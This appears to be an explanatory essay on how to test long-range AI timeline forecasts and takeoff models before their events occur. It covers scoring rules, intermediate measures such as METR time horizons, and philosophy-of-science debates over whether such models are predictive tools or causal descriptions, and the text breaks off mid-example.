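# How to test long-range AI forecasts and takeoff models before their events occur

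## What these forecasts predict and why they cannot simply be scored

A long-range AI forecast estimates when artificial intelligence will reach some level of capability, and no one can check it before the decisions that depend on it must be made. The older forecasting literature uses "long-range" for horizons of ten years or more. AI forecasts can pose the same difficulty over much shorter horizons, because a government that waits two years to see whether a two-year forecast comes true has by then made its choice. Forecasters also make claims about the speed of progress. "Takeoff" usually means the period in which AI systems do a large part of AI research themselves, and a takeoff model describes how fast capability grows once that happens.

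*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives a dated forecast. In April and May 2026 the institute asked its standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, along with a group of superforecasters (people with outstanding records on short-range questions), when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert answered 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100.

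The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a takeoff model that also forecasts many dates. It uses one set of equations to compute when an Automated Coder will arrive and when superintelligence, AI much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task, will follow. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the first milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The model could be wrong about the dates but right about the speed of takeoff, for example if the Automated Coder arrived three years later than forecast and superintelligence followed after exactly the interval the model gave.

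### Four ways of making a forecast

The simplest method is to ask people. The research group AI Impacts has done so since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says the latest round sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues and got 1,580 usable responses. The answers date from December 2024, and people at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, since those companies publish less and less at such venues. Crowd forecasting sites are a looser version of this method, in which volunteers can revise their forecasts at any time.

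A trend model forecasts by fitting a curve to past data and extending it, instead of relying on opinion. It does not explain what produces the trend. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses this method several times to forecast one milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). This is roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI alone than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. Extending the trend in AI company staff's estimates of how much AI multiplies their output gave mid-2028. Extending the trend in Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is at each level of automation gave late 2027. Neither curve accounts for the effect of automation on later progress, and staff may well overestimate their own gains.

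A mechanism model includes that effect in its equations. Better AI writes code faster and picks better experiments, which speeds up the software improvements that make AI better still, while diminishing returns slow this cycle. The AI Futures Project's model works like this. When the project kept only the runs that matched a recent outside estimate of how much AI already speeds up research at Anthropic, the median date for SAR was February 2027, earlier than the date from any of the project's simple curves.

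Even so, the mechanism relies on a trend to estimate how much effective compute (computing power, adjusted for the efficiency of the software that runs on it) an Automated Coder needs. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that they used to estimate this from the length of coding task that AI can complete. They concede that nobody knows what length corresponds to full automation, or whether any finite length does. Since August 2026, their preferred method has started from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. They estimate how long "uplift minus one" takes to double, subtracting one because an uplift of one means no help. They then project these doublings forward until uplift reaches the level of an Automated Coder. For example, an uplift of 1.5 would become 2, then 3, then 5.

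The fourth method is the detailed scenario. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a story that starts in mid-2025, moves from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year, and then splits into two endings. Its stated aim is predictive accuracy, but exactly what it predicts is not obvious. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, co-author Lifland said that each added detail makes the story more useful to argue with but less likely to be true as a whole. The team put the probability of the particular goals that the AIs develop in the story at perhaps 10% or 20%.

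A scenario made up of the most likely event at each step would still be unlikely as a whole. Lifland gives the example of a 3% chance each month that something very strange happens. In any given month, the most likely outcome is that nothing strange happens, but over two years the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%.

The year in the title *AI 2027* was the authors' modal year, the single most likely one. Their medians were later, as happens when a distribution has a long tail of late dates. Scott Alexander, another author, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. An uneventful 2027 would therefore count against the authors' beliefs, but less than the title suggests.

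### How scoring normally works

A forecaster is calibrated if, among all the events to which she gives 70%, about 70% happen. Calibration is easy to achieve by quoting the historical average every time, so tournaments also use scoring rules. The Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and a constant answer of 50% always scores 0.25. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It is never above zero, higher is better, and it falls without limit as that probability approaches zero. Under both rules, a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability she believes.

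| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not | Log score, event happens | Log score, event does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | −0.51 | −0.92 |

On a single question, the forecaster who gave the higher probability scores better whenever the event happens, whatever its real chance was. Repeated questions can show which forecaster is better, but it takes many of them. If one forecaster gives 90% and another gives 60% on each of ten questions, and nine of the events happen, their average Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.18, where lower is better. If six happen, the scores are 0.33 and 0.24. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a season in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best forecasting bots by 0.26 points per question. The p-value was 0.935, so the season gave no real evidence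 about which team was better.

### Why this fails for AGI and takeoff

The most obvious obstacle is that a forecast for 2050 takes more than two decades to resolve. The evidence that some people forecast well covers much shorter periods. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, described in the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead distinguished events that would happen from those that would not as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. That result is evidence of real skill, but it doesn't show how accurate superforecasters would be 9,000 days ahead.

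A different problem with short forecasts is that the event happens only once. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, puts SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, while AI Futures calls it likely. Suppose these mean 45% and 60%. If SAR arrives in 2027, the Brier scores will be 0.30 and 0.16, and if it does not, 0.20 and 0.36. One forecast will score better, but both forecasters thought either result quite possible, so one outcome cannot show whose method was better. Pooling many AI milestones helps less than it seems to, because the milestones are not independent. If overall progress is faster than people expected, all the dates move together. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists the lack of resolved forecasts for calibration among the field's main weaknesses.

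They also warn that the uncertainty may not resolve before the important decisions are made. On a fast-takeoff view this is close to certain. If an SAR soon builds something far more capable than itself, a forecast that predicted this will be confirmed too late to help anyone prepare.

Some forecasts can be scored only if a condition holds. The AI Futures forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but the people who made it urge the industry to slow down or pause. If the industry does, the condition fails and the forecast can never be scored. Skill at unconditional questions also may not carry over to conditional ones. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* mentions a Forecasting Research Institute test in which AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions, though the test took place about a year before the post and the bots have improved since. Other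 forecasts don't define what they predict. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points to the last prediction in the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, which is just "AGI 2027". The report grades its own predictions every year, and it is hard to see how it will grade this one.

### Quantities that people can measure now

Testing these forecasts early requires intermediate measurements, such as an AI system's **time horizon**. This is the length of task the system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known series of time horizons. The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026 and 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, when METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The jump comes from adding one model, so it doesn't show that horizons double every 18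 days. The success rate also matters, because a system's 50% horizon is longer than its 80% horizon.

The **Epoch Capabilities Index** (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Suppose model A solves 90% of an easy test and 20% of a hard one, and model B, tested only on the hard one, solves 40%. Because the index estimates both the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models, it can still rank B above A. Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI.

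**Research speed-up** is the factor by which AI assistance multiplies the pace of AI research. At a speed-up of 1.7, twelve months of research produce the progress that would otherwise take about twenty. This is a stronger claim than saying each employee works 1.7 times as fast, because research also needs computing power for experiments, and faster employees do not add any. Lifland and colleagues derive the 1.7 figure from METR's November 2026 study at Anthropic. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a similar measure.

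A **likelihood ratio** is the probability of a piece of evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. If a fast-takeoff model gives a result a 60% chance and a slow-takeoff model gives it 15%, the ratio is 4. A reader who started with odds of one to three for the fast model, a probability of 25%, should multiply those odds by 4 once the result comes in, which gives four to three, or 57%.

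### How far current forecasts diverge

The third commonly cited forecast comes from Metaculus, a crowd forecasting site, where Anthony (2020) posted the question *When will the first general AI system be devised*. To count, one unified system must pass several tests, including a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio, according to the copy of the criteria in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*. In late October 2025, the community's estimate was June 2033. A copy that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026 shows September 2032, and Metaculus's own list of questions showed October 2032 in late July.

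| Forecast | Event | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | SAR: AI can take over all of AI research | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | TED-AI: AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | Same | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system that passes a fixed set of tests | None | October 2032 |
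| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AGI as defined above, by the verdict of most panellists | AGI before 2100, to which the median expert gives 80% | 2050 (half the probability between 2039 and 2065); superforecasters 2047 |

Part of the spread comes from differences in definition, and that part can be large. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave 2042 as the even-odds date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and 2098 for the point at which every occupation could be automated. Portfolio notes that the researchers who ran the survey cannot fully explain the 56-year gap.

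Differences in definition do not explain the whole gap between the forecasts, as Sarma and colleagues also conclude. TED-AI requires at least as much capability as the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI, and the AI Futures authors give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The institute's median expert gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 if it comes this century, or about 20% after multiplying by the 80% chance that it does. The panel answered half a year earlier, before the METR study, and its question also requires a product on the market and the agreement of most panellists, but these differences seem too small to explain the gap. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also found that disagreement between experts made up about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty the other half.

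Some of the disagreement is about what the measurements mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone can expect AGI late without expecting slow benchmark progress, because they think benchmarks are weak evidence of how close AGI is. It calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize. Two forecasters who differ in this way could predict the same benchmark scores for next year and still predict AGI decades apart.

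## Deciding whether a model is a predictive tool or a description of causes

Someone can use a takeoff model because they think its equations describe what drives AI research, or they can have no view on that and use it because it turns recent data into dates. The difference hardly matters for forecasts one month ahead, but it does matter when deciding how far beyond the data to trust the model and which observations would count as evidence against it.

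Realists take a model to be a true description of the world, while instrumentalists treat it only as a tool for prediction. Either attitude can be taken towards a trend model or a mechanism model. Someone can think that a straight line on a chart of AI progress reflects a real and stable regularity, and someone else can use an elaborate mechanism model only to get predictions. Williams and Drayson make a similar point about the study of the mind in *Realism and instrumentalism in Bayesian cognitive science*. Some psychologists use probability theory only to describe how people's judgements depend on the evidence they receive, while others claim that the brain itself carries out the calculation. Philosophers often call the first group instrumentalists and the second realists. Williams and Drayson disagree, because a psychologist who leaves out the mechanism has chosen to describe less but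 can still believe that the description is true.

### Judging a model by its predictions

The economist Milton Friedman defended the instrumentalist attitude in a 1953 essay on method. Critics of economic theory had complained that businessmen do not make decisions by consulting marginal cost curves. Friedman thought this was irrelevant. He argued that an important theory explains a lot with a little, so it has to leave out most of what is going on, and its assumptions will always be false as descriptions. In his view, the assumptions just have to be good enough approximations for the purpose, and the only way to find out whether they are is to check the theory's predictions.

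Friedman used the formula for a falling body, s = ½gt², where s is the distance in feet, t is the time in seconds and g is about 32. It holds exactly only in a vacuum. It still predicts the fall of a compact ball from a roof almost exactly, even though the air pressure there is 15 pounds per square inch, but it fails for a feather dropped from the same roof. For a ball dropped from an aeroplane at 30,000 feet, the formula predicts that the first 10,000 feet will take 25 seconds and that the ball will then be moving at 800 feet per second. The real fall takes noticeably longer, even though the air is thinner there than at the roof. Measuring how close the air is to a vacuum therefore would not have shown where the formula works. Friedman concluded that a statement of the circumstances in which a formula works is part of the hypothesis, and that people improve this statement with experience.

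No one has that kind of experience with takeoff. Friedman wanted a hypothesis to be tested on the class of phenomena it is meant to explain, and no takeoff has happened yet. He also observed that when the right kind of evidence is hard to get, people are tempted to use evidence that is easier to get and treat it as equally relevant. On a strict reading of his rule, a benchmark score that matches a takeoff model's output tests only the model's benchmark forecasts.

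Elsewhere in the essay, Friedman was less strict. He compared two hypotheses that both correctly imply that leaves are denser on the south side of a tree, and less so where something shades that side. In the first, leaves arrange themselves as if each one worked out where it would get the most sunlight and could move there at once. In the second, leaves grow better where there is more light. Friedman preferred the second because it belongs to a more general theory that has survived tests on many other phenomena, and he counted those tests as indirect evidence for it. By the same reasoning, a takeoff model would gain some support if its account of research also fitted fields where no AI was involved.

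The philosopher Bas van Fraassen defended a more careful relative of instrumentalism in his 1980 book *The Scientific Image*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* explains that, unlike older instrumentalists, he took statements about electrons literally, so a theory's claim that electrons exist is either true or false. But a scientist can accept the theory and remain agnostic about electrons. She need only believe that the theory is **empirically adequate**, which means roughly that everything it implies about observable things and events is true. Accepting a theory also means committing to work within it and answer questions in its terms. Forecasters often talk about their models in this way. A modeller who gives February 2027 as a median date may only be reporting what the model implies, and one has to ask separately whether she believes it.

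### Whether success is evidence of truth

The best-known argument for realism comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who wrote in 1975 that realism "is the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". If nothing like electrons existed, it would be very strange for theories about electrons to predict so many experiments correctly. Van Fraassen answered with an analogy to natural selection. Scientists discard theories that predict badly, so the surviving ones predict well, whether or not they are true. A realist can respond that selection explains why the surviving theories have fitted past results, but gives no reason to expect any one of them to fit the next result.

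Both sides are arguing about theories with long records of success, but takeoff models have hardly any record. Much of their agreement with past data comes from calibration, in which modellers adjust the parameters until the output matches. A model can match the data this way even if it is wrong about the causes. Realists therefore put most weight on novel predictions, meaning results that were not used to build the theory. For example, the French physicist Augustin Fresnel developed a wave theory of light in the early nineteenth century, which implied that a bright spot should appear in the middle of the shadow of a round disc. This seemed absurd, but experimenters looked for the spot and found it.

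Fresnel's theory is also awkward for realists, because he came to think of light as a vibration in an elastic solid, the ether, which does not exist. *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (Laudan, 1981) lists many successful theories that were wrong about what exists, including the phlogiston theory of chemistry and the caloric theory of heat. It also argues that getting the causes right does not guarantee good predictions. Lu's *Handout of Laudan's "A Confutation of Convergent Realism"* gives Laudan's example of early atomic theories in chemistry, which were unsuccessful even though atoms are real. This second argument may be more useful for AI forecasts. A takeoff model can include all the right causes and still get the dates badly wrong, because the dates depend on how strong each cause is.

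Most realists have responded by claiming less. They look for the parts of old theories that survived when scientists abandoned the rest, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* places this search at the centre of the debate. In 1989 the philosopher John Worrall proposed that the surviving part is structure. When physicists moved from Fresnel's ether to James Clerk Maxwell's electromagnetic field, they gave up Fresnel's account of what light is but kept his equations for how much light a surface reflects. Worrall called the continuity "one of form or structure" (quoted in the encyclopedia's *Structural Realism*). On this view, called **structural realism**, a successful theory is a good guide to how things are related but not to what they are.

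Structural realism is an appealing way to read a takeoff model, since nobody can say exactly what "research effort" will mean when a million copies of an AI system supply it. A structural realist could leave that open and believe only that effort and progress will stay related in the same way. But the form of that relationship doesn't determine whether takeoff will be fast, which is what most people want to know. The same equation produces a feedback loop that speeds up if the returns parameter r (the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once) is above 1, and one that slows down if r is below 1.

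### Unobserved events and unobservable things

An AI takeoff is observable in van Fraassen's sense, and is unobserved only because it lies in the future. His rough test is that a thing is observable if there are circumstances in which we would observe it with our unaided senses, were it present to us. Hricko's *How to understand empirical adequacy as an aim of science* gives the standard examples of something observable, the moons of Jupiter, and something unobservable, electrons. Philosophers argue about electrons because no one can see one. But if a company lays off its human researchers and its AI systems continue the work faster, people will be able to watch this happen.

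Van Fraassen's standard covers future events. Hricko quotes his insistence that a theory must fit all the actual phenomena, including those that nobody ever observes. Hricko prefers a weaker standard that includes only phenomena somebody does observe, but future observations still count. If a takeoff happens and a model got it wrong, the model fails by either standard. Someone who believes a takeoff forecast therefore holds only the kind of belief that van Fraassen thought accepting a theory involves. McMullin (2003), in *Van Fraassen's Unappreciated Realism*, makes the related but broader point that van Fraassen's position seems to be realist about large parts of natural science.

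Doubts about whether unobservable things such as electrons exist do not justify distrust of takeoff forecasts. That distrust needs a separate argument about whether past data support claims about the future. The philosopher Gideon Rosen compared the hypothesis that a theory is empirically adequate, meaning that it fits all observable phenomena, past, present and future, with the hypothesis that it fits everything observed so far. Current evidence does not favour either one. Van Fraassen conceded this, saying that belief in empirical adequacy also involves taking a risk. A realist and an instrumentalist who both expect a takeoff in 2028 therefore take the same risk of being wrong about that year.

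The old dispute still matters for some parts of a takeoff model. Nobody can observe the parameter r directly, for instance. Van Fraassen described a similar case, Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge, as filling in a value that the theory had left open. An instrumentalist can treat an estimate of r the same way, without asking whether r corresponds to a single feature of the world. She still has reason to worry if two methods of estimating r give 0.7 and 1.5, because the model then has no definite output.

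Claims about what would have happened are harder for someone who asks only that a model be empirically adequate. If governments slow AI down, "takeoff would have come in 2028 without the slowdown" does not describe any actual event, so even perfect empirical adequacy would not cover it. Research speed-up has the same problem, since it compares the research a company did with what it would have done without AI. Van Fraassen thought such statements are true or false only once the context settles what to hold constant. Here one has to specify whether the company without AI would have had the same staff and computing power. A realist about causes can add that, once this is settled, the model may be right or wrong about the answer. Anyone who uses a takeoff model to decide whether a cap on computing power would delay superintelligence is relying on it for this kind of claim, because at most one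 of the two futures being compared will happen.

### Forecasting under conditions that have no record

The main argument against treating a takeoff model purely as a tool is that a tool's past success is a reason to use it again only in similar conditions. In a takeoff, AI systems replace the people whose work produced all the past data, so the conditions are different by definition. So it seems a forecaster must also have a view on what causes progress and whether those causes will still operate.

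Suppose, for example, that a neighbour puts up a wall overnight that shades the south side of Friedman's tree. If the leaves behave as if they could move at once, they will be in new positions by morning. If they simply grow better in the light, the change will take a season. Both hypotheses make the same predictions for undisturbed trees, so even a perfect record on those trees could not show which hypothesis to use after the wall goes up.

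The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that saying what makes conditions "similar" is harder than it looks. He called a thing **grue** if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the first description implies that emeralds first examined after the date will be green, and the second implies that they will be blue. Goodman's own solution was to appeal to our habits, since people have made many successful predictions with "green" and none with "grue".

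A time-horizon trend raises the same problem. Suppose an AI system can complete 3-hour tasks at an 80% success rate, and this task length has been doubling every four months. Three hypotheses fit the record equally well and lead to the same forecast for the next twelve months.

| Hypothesis | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every four months continues | 24 hours | 192 hours, about five working weeks |
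| After a year AI takes over research, and doubling becomes monthly | 24 hours | 98,304 hours, about 49 working years |
| Progress stops after a year | 24 hours | 24 hours |

Goodman's appeal to habit would favour the top row. But "grue" seems silly partly because we know of no reason for emeralds to change colour on a particular date. In AI research there is a reason to suspect a break, since different researchers will be doing the work. Whether that reason is good depends on what produces the trend, so the puzzle lends some support to the argument for causes. It also raises a problem for causal claims, because "research effort brings returns at rate r" fits past data no better than "research effort brings returns at rate r until AI supplies the effort, and at half that rate afterwards".

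In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made a related argument, now called the **Lucas critique**. Economists had used past data to estimate how quantities such as inflation and unemployment move together, and had advised governments based on those estimates. Lucas pointed out that people's behaviour depends on the policies they expect, so a new policy can change the estimated relationship. For example, higher inflation had tended to go with lower unemployment. But if a government tries to keep unemployment low through permanently high inflation, workers and firms will expect the inflation and set wages and prices accordingly, and the trade-off will disappear. Lucas wanted models that start from things a policy does not change, such as people's preferences and the available technology.

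AI trend lines are open to the same criticism. Their slope depends on how much companies spend on computing power, whom they hire and which skills they train their systems for, and companies revise these decisions as AI improves. Modellers who build mechanism models try to do what Lucas recommended, by finding parameters that stay the same when everything else changes. But the available estimates of r come from years in which humans did most of the research, and modellers assume the same value will hold when AI does it. That assumption could be true, but the parameter's presence in a causal equation is no evidence for it.

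An instrumentalist will say that causal stories, like any other model, can be tested only by their predictions. On this view, if r has stayed constant while the field moved from small laboratories to large ones and from one generation of chips to the next, that is a good reason to expect it to stay constant through another change, but only because it is predictive success over a wider range of conditions. Friedman preferred the growth hypothesis about leaves for this kind of reason. The instrumentalist can add that a true theory is also empirically adequate, so the probability that a theory is true can never be higher than the probability that it is adequate. Someone who only wants the forecast therefore gains nothing by also assuming that the mechanism is real.

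Hooker and Hooker (2018), in *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism*, consider machine-learning systems that predict outputs from inputs without any account a person could interpret. They find that a good enough predictor of this kind would do as well as an interpretable model for nearly every practical use. The possible exception is a bifurcation, a point at which the behaviour of a system changes its form. A research loop that went from slowing down to speeding up would be an example. They suspect that prediction-only methods cannot handle such points, because computers round off numbers and tiny differences can have large effects there, though they do not consider the argument final. The rounding problem would also apply to a takeoff model run on a computer. A better reason to want equations in this case is that a person can sometimes use them to work out on paper where the threshold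 lies, whereas a predictor trained only on data from one side of it has no examples from the other.

The instrumentalist is right about how people test causal claims, but this doesn't justify a forecast that rests on the headline trend alone. Forecasting across a change requires a relationship that holds before and after it, and some evidence that it does. A realist will call this relationship a cause, though an instrumentalist can call it a regularity of wide scope. No one has to be certain of the relationship to use it. Suppose a reader thinks a model's mechanism has a 30% chance of being roughly right, and that its takeoff forecast has an 80% chance of coming true if the mechanism is right and a 20% chance if it is not. She should give the forecast a probability of 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 38%. If separate tests of the mechanism raise her 30% to 60%, the forecast's probability rises to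 56%. Another year of data that fits the trend would not have the same effect if rival models had predicted that data equally well.

### Why nobody can verify such a model

Modellers in the earth sciences faced these problems when governments began to rely on their work to choose sites for nuclear waste. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argue that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, in the sense of showing that it is true. Verification is possible only in a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, where nothing from outside can interfere. In their example, an author says she will stay at home and revise her paper if it rains tomorrow. It rains, but she goes out because her mother has died. Her statement was incomplete rather than false. Forecasts of AI progress also have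 unstated conditions, about wars, chip supplies and new laws.

When a prediction fails in an open system, the modeller often cannot tell which of her assumptions is wrong. Success can be just as hard to interpret, since several different models may give the same output, and two errors in one model may cancel out. Suppose the pace of AI research equals the speed-up in coding raised to a power that represents how much coding matters. If AI makes coding 4 times as fast and the true power is 0.25, research goes 1.41 times as fast as it would without AI. A modeller who believes that coding is only twice as fast and the power is 0.5 also gets 1.41, so her model matches the data perfectly despite both errors. If coding then becomes another hundred times faster, research will go about 4.5 times as fast as without AI, but her model will predict 14 times.

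As a precaution, hydrologists commonly calibrate a model on one part of their measurements and then check it against the rest. Oreskes and her co-authors object that the model usually does badly on the check, so the modellers adjust it again and the check becomes more calibration. Borrowing van Fraassen's term, they call the result "forced empirical adequacy". They also cite a review of five studies in which researchers compared groundwater models' predictions with what later happened. None of the models had predicted accurately. Typically the modellers had misunderstood the system or failed to foresee a change in it, and several had calibrated their models on short runs of data that did not cover the range of natural conditions. We can't infer a failure rate for AI forecasts from five groundwater studies, but AI forecasters also have to work with short runs of data.

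A model can still be confirmed to some degree, becoming more credible as it agrees with more observations and more varied ones. Oreskes and colleagues think models are mainly useful for showing which quantities most need further study. In ecological modelling, Rykiel (1996) found that some authors considered validation impossible, some thought modellers could only show a model to be invalid, and others treated validation as a routine part of building a model.

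In a 2009 paper on climate models, the philosopher Wendy Parker proposed testing whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose. Scientists already know that climate models contain false assumptions, she noted, so it makes little sense to ask whether the data confirm them as true. She later added that adequacy depends on who is using the model and how, as well as on the model's fit to the world. A government might find a takeoff model adequate for judging whether superintelligence is likely to follow automated coding within months or within decades, but useless for predicting the year. Parker's approach doesn't require belief in the whole mechanism, but it does require more than past accuracy, because the user needs some understanding of the system to judge which of the model's errors will matter for her purpose.

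Oreskes and colleagues had already criticised an earlier use of the phrase by researchers working on the proposed waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The researchers had asked only that their models be adequate for a given purpose, which was to comply with federal regulations. That left open whether the regulations were adequate. A company could similarly choose a planning question so easy that its favourite AI forecasting model would be adequate for it. The best protection is to write down the purpose and the required accuracy before looking at the results.

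### Three forecasts, each read in both ways

An instrumentalist can extend a time-horizon trend line for as long as companies keep developing AI in roughly the way they did when METR collected the data. To test the line, she should forecast the horizons of coming models before anyone measures them and compare her errors with those of a rival rule, such as a slower doubling time. Friedman used two standards to judge whether a theory works well enough: the accuracy of the available alternatives and the cost of a better theory. If the line does well, she can keep using it, but not past the point where research is automated.

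A realist thinks a steady cause, such as growth in computing power, produces the slope. He can extend the line for as long as he expects that growth to last, and he should expect the line to bend when the growth changes. To test this, he would look for periods or companies in which computing power grew more slowly and see whether time horizons did too. He would also check whether the trend looks the same on other kinds of task, since a time horizon that depends heavily on the choice of tasks may not measure any single ability.

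**A growth-theory takeoff model.** As a predictive tool, the AI Futures Project's model turns assumptions into dates, and users can trust it for the kinds of output where it has a good track record. The modellers can test it by publishing forecasts now for quantities that will be measured within a year, such as coding uplift or research speed-up, and keeping the parameters fixed until the results are in. If they change the parameters every quarter, they may well improve the forecast, but the model will then fit the data closely because it was adjusted to do so. Even accurate forecasts of these quantities would be only weak evidence that the model is right about the years after full automation.

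The realist reading allows more ambitious uses, such as predicting what would happen if a government capped computing power or if a company automated coding but not the choice of experiments. It also needs more evidence. Researchers would have to estimate the parameters by methods that use different data and find that the values agree. They would also want cases in which only one input changed, such as a laboratory that suddenly received far more computing power for the same staff. A structural realist could make do with evidence that the same form of equation fits research in many fields, but would still need a good estimate of r for AI before forecasting anything.

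Van Fraassen thought of a theory as a family of models, each describing a way the world could be if the theory were true. The theory is empirically adequate if at least one of these models fits all the phenomena. The scenario *AI 2027* presents two members of such a family, one for each of its endings. An instrumentalist can score its dated details one at a time, but a few misses do not refute the views behind it, because its authors never expected every detail to come true. However, if they could write a new version to suit any outcome, no outcome would count against those views. Friedman asked that a hypothesis have implications definite enough for observation to show them wrong. A scenario meets that demand only if its authors name some outcomes that none of their versions would lead them to expect.

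A realist reads the scenario as claiming that automated coding speeds up research and that faster research leads to superintelligence. Each link can be tested when the events happen, even if they happen earlier or later than forecast. Suppose that companies automate coding in 2029, two years later than in the scenario, and that their research then speeds up about as much as predicted. That would support the causal claim even though the dates were wrong. If companies instead automate coding on schedule and their research barely speeds up, there would be much less reason to believe the later steps of the scenario, despite the correct date.

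## Whether a forecast is itself evidence for what it predicts

People often cite a forecast as a reason to expect the event it predicts. A minister might say that her country should prepare for superintelligence by 2028 because leading forecasters expect it by then. She may be trusting their judgement, which makes the forecast a kind of testimony. She may mean that the data they used point to 2028, in which case she could cite the data directly. Or she may mean only that a model gives 2028 under certain assumptions.

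### Testimony, data and assumptions

A forecast made in 2026 can be evidence about 2028 only because present facts affect both the forecast and the outcome. Later events can't influence an earlier forecast. If research inside the AI companies is going better than outsiders know, superintelligence will probably come sooner, and well-informed forecasters will probably name earlier dates. A listener therefore learns most from a forecast when the forecaster has information or skill the listener lacks, and little if the listener has studied the same data equally well.

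The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of testimony supports a claim. Suppose a reader gives a 25% chance, or odds of one to three, that AI will take over all of AI research by the end of 2028. A careful forecaster then predicts that it will. She would make this prediction 80% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false. The ratio is 2, so the reader's odds become two to three, which is a probability of 40%. Another forecaster has announced every year for a decade that full automation is two years away, and he would have done so again whatever the evidence. The probability of his prediction is 100% in either case, so the ratio is 1 and the reader should stay at 25%, even if he is sincere and turns out to be right. An early date is similarly weak evidence when it comes from a newspaper that prints only the earliest one it can find, because some forecaster will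 nearly always have named an early date.

Changes in a forecast can mislead too. The title of *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* (2026) gives one forecaster's probability of an AI catastrophe, up from 3.38% a year earlier. Part of the rise came from new views about AI, but the more fundamental reason was that the forecaster now considered the old method of discounting the result completely wrong. A reader who saw only the two numbers might think there had been alarming news that year.

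A forecaster's confidence does not matter to a reader who can examine the data herself. If one forecaster is 95% sure and another is 55% sure because of the same chart, the reader has the same evidence either way.

A model's output follows from its assumptions much as a theorem follows from axioms. Running the model produces no new facts about AI, but it can still change a reasonable person's mind, because nobody sees all the consequences of what they already believe. Someone who accepts each assumption but is surprised that together they imply a takeoff within a year must either accept the takeoff or give up an assumption, and giving one up is sometimes sensible. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* answers critics who expect slow change by saying that the project's strongest response is its "entire corpus", including its forecasts of timelines and takeoff. Those forecasts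 explain why the project expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years. But a critic who rejects the assumptions will only learn precisely where the two sides disagree.

### Counting shared evidence once

Several forecasters who agree are more convincing than one if they have different evidence. Suppose a study of AI companies will find a large research speed-up with probability 60% if full automation is coming by 2028, and 20% if it isn't. Seeing a large speed-up in the study gives a reader a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of automation by 2028. Now suppose she only hears from forecasters who have read the study. Each forecaster understands it correctly nine times out of ten, and predicts automation if he thinks the speed-up was large. One such prediction has a likelihood ratio of 0.58 to 0.26, or about 2.2, which would raise her probability of automation by 2028 from 25%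 to 43%.

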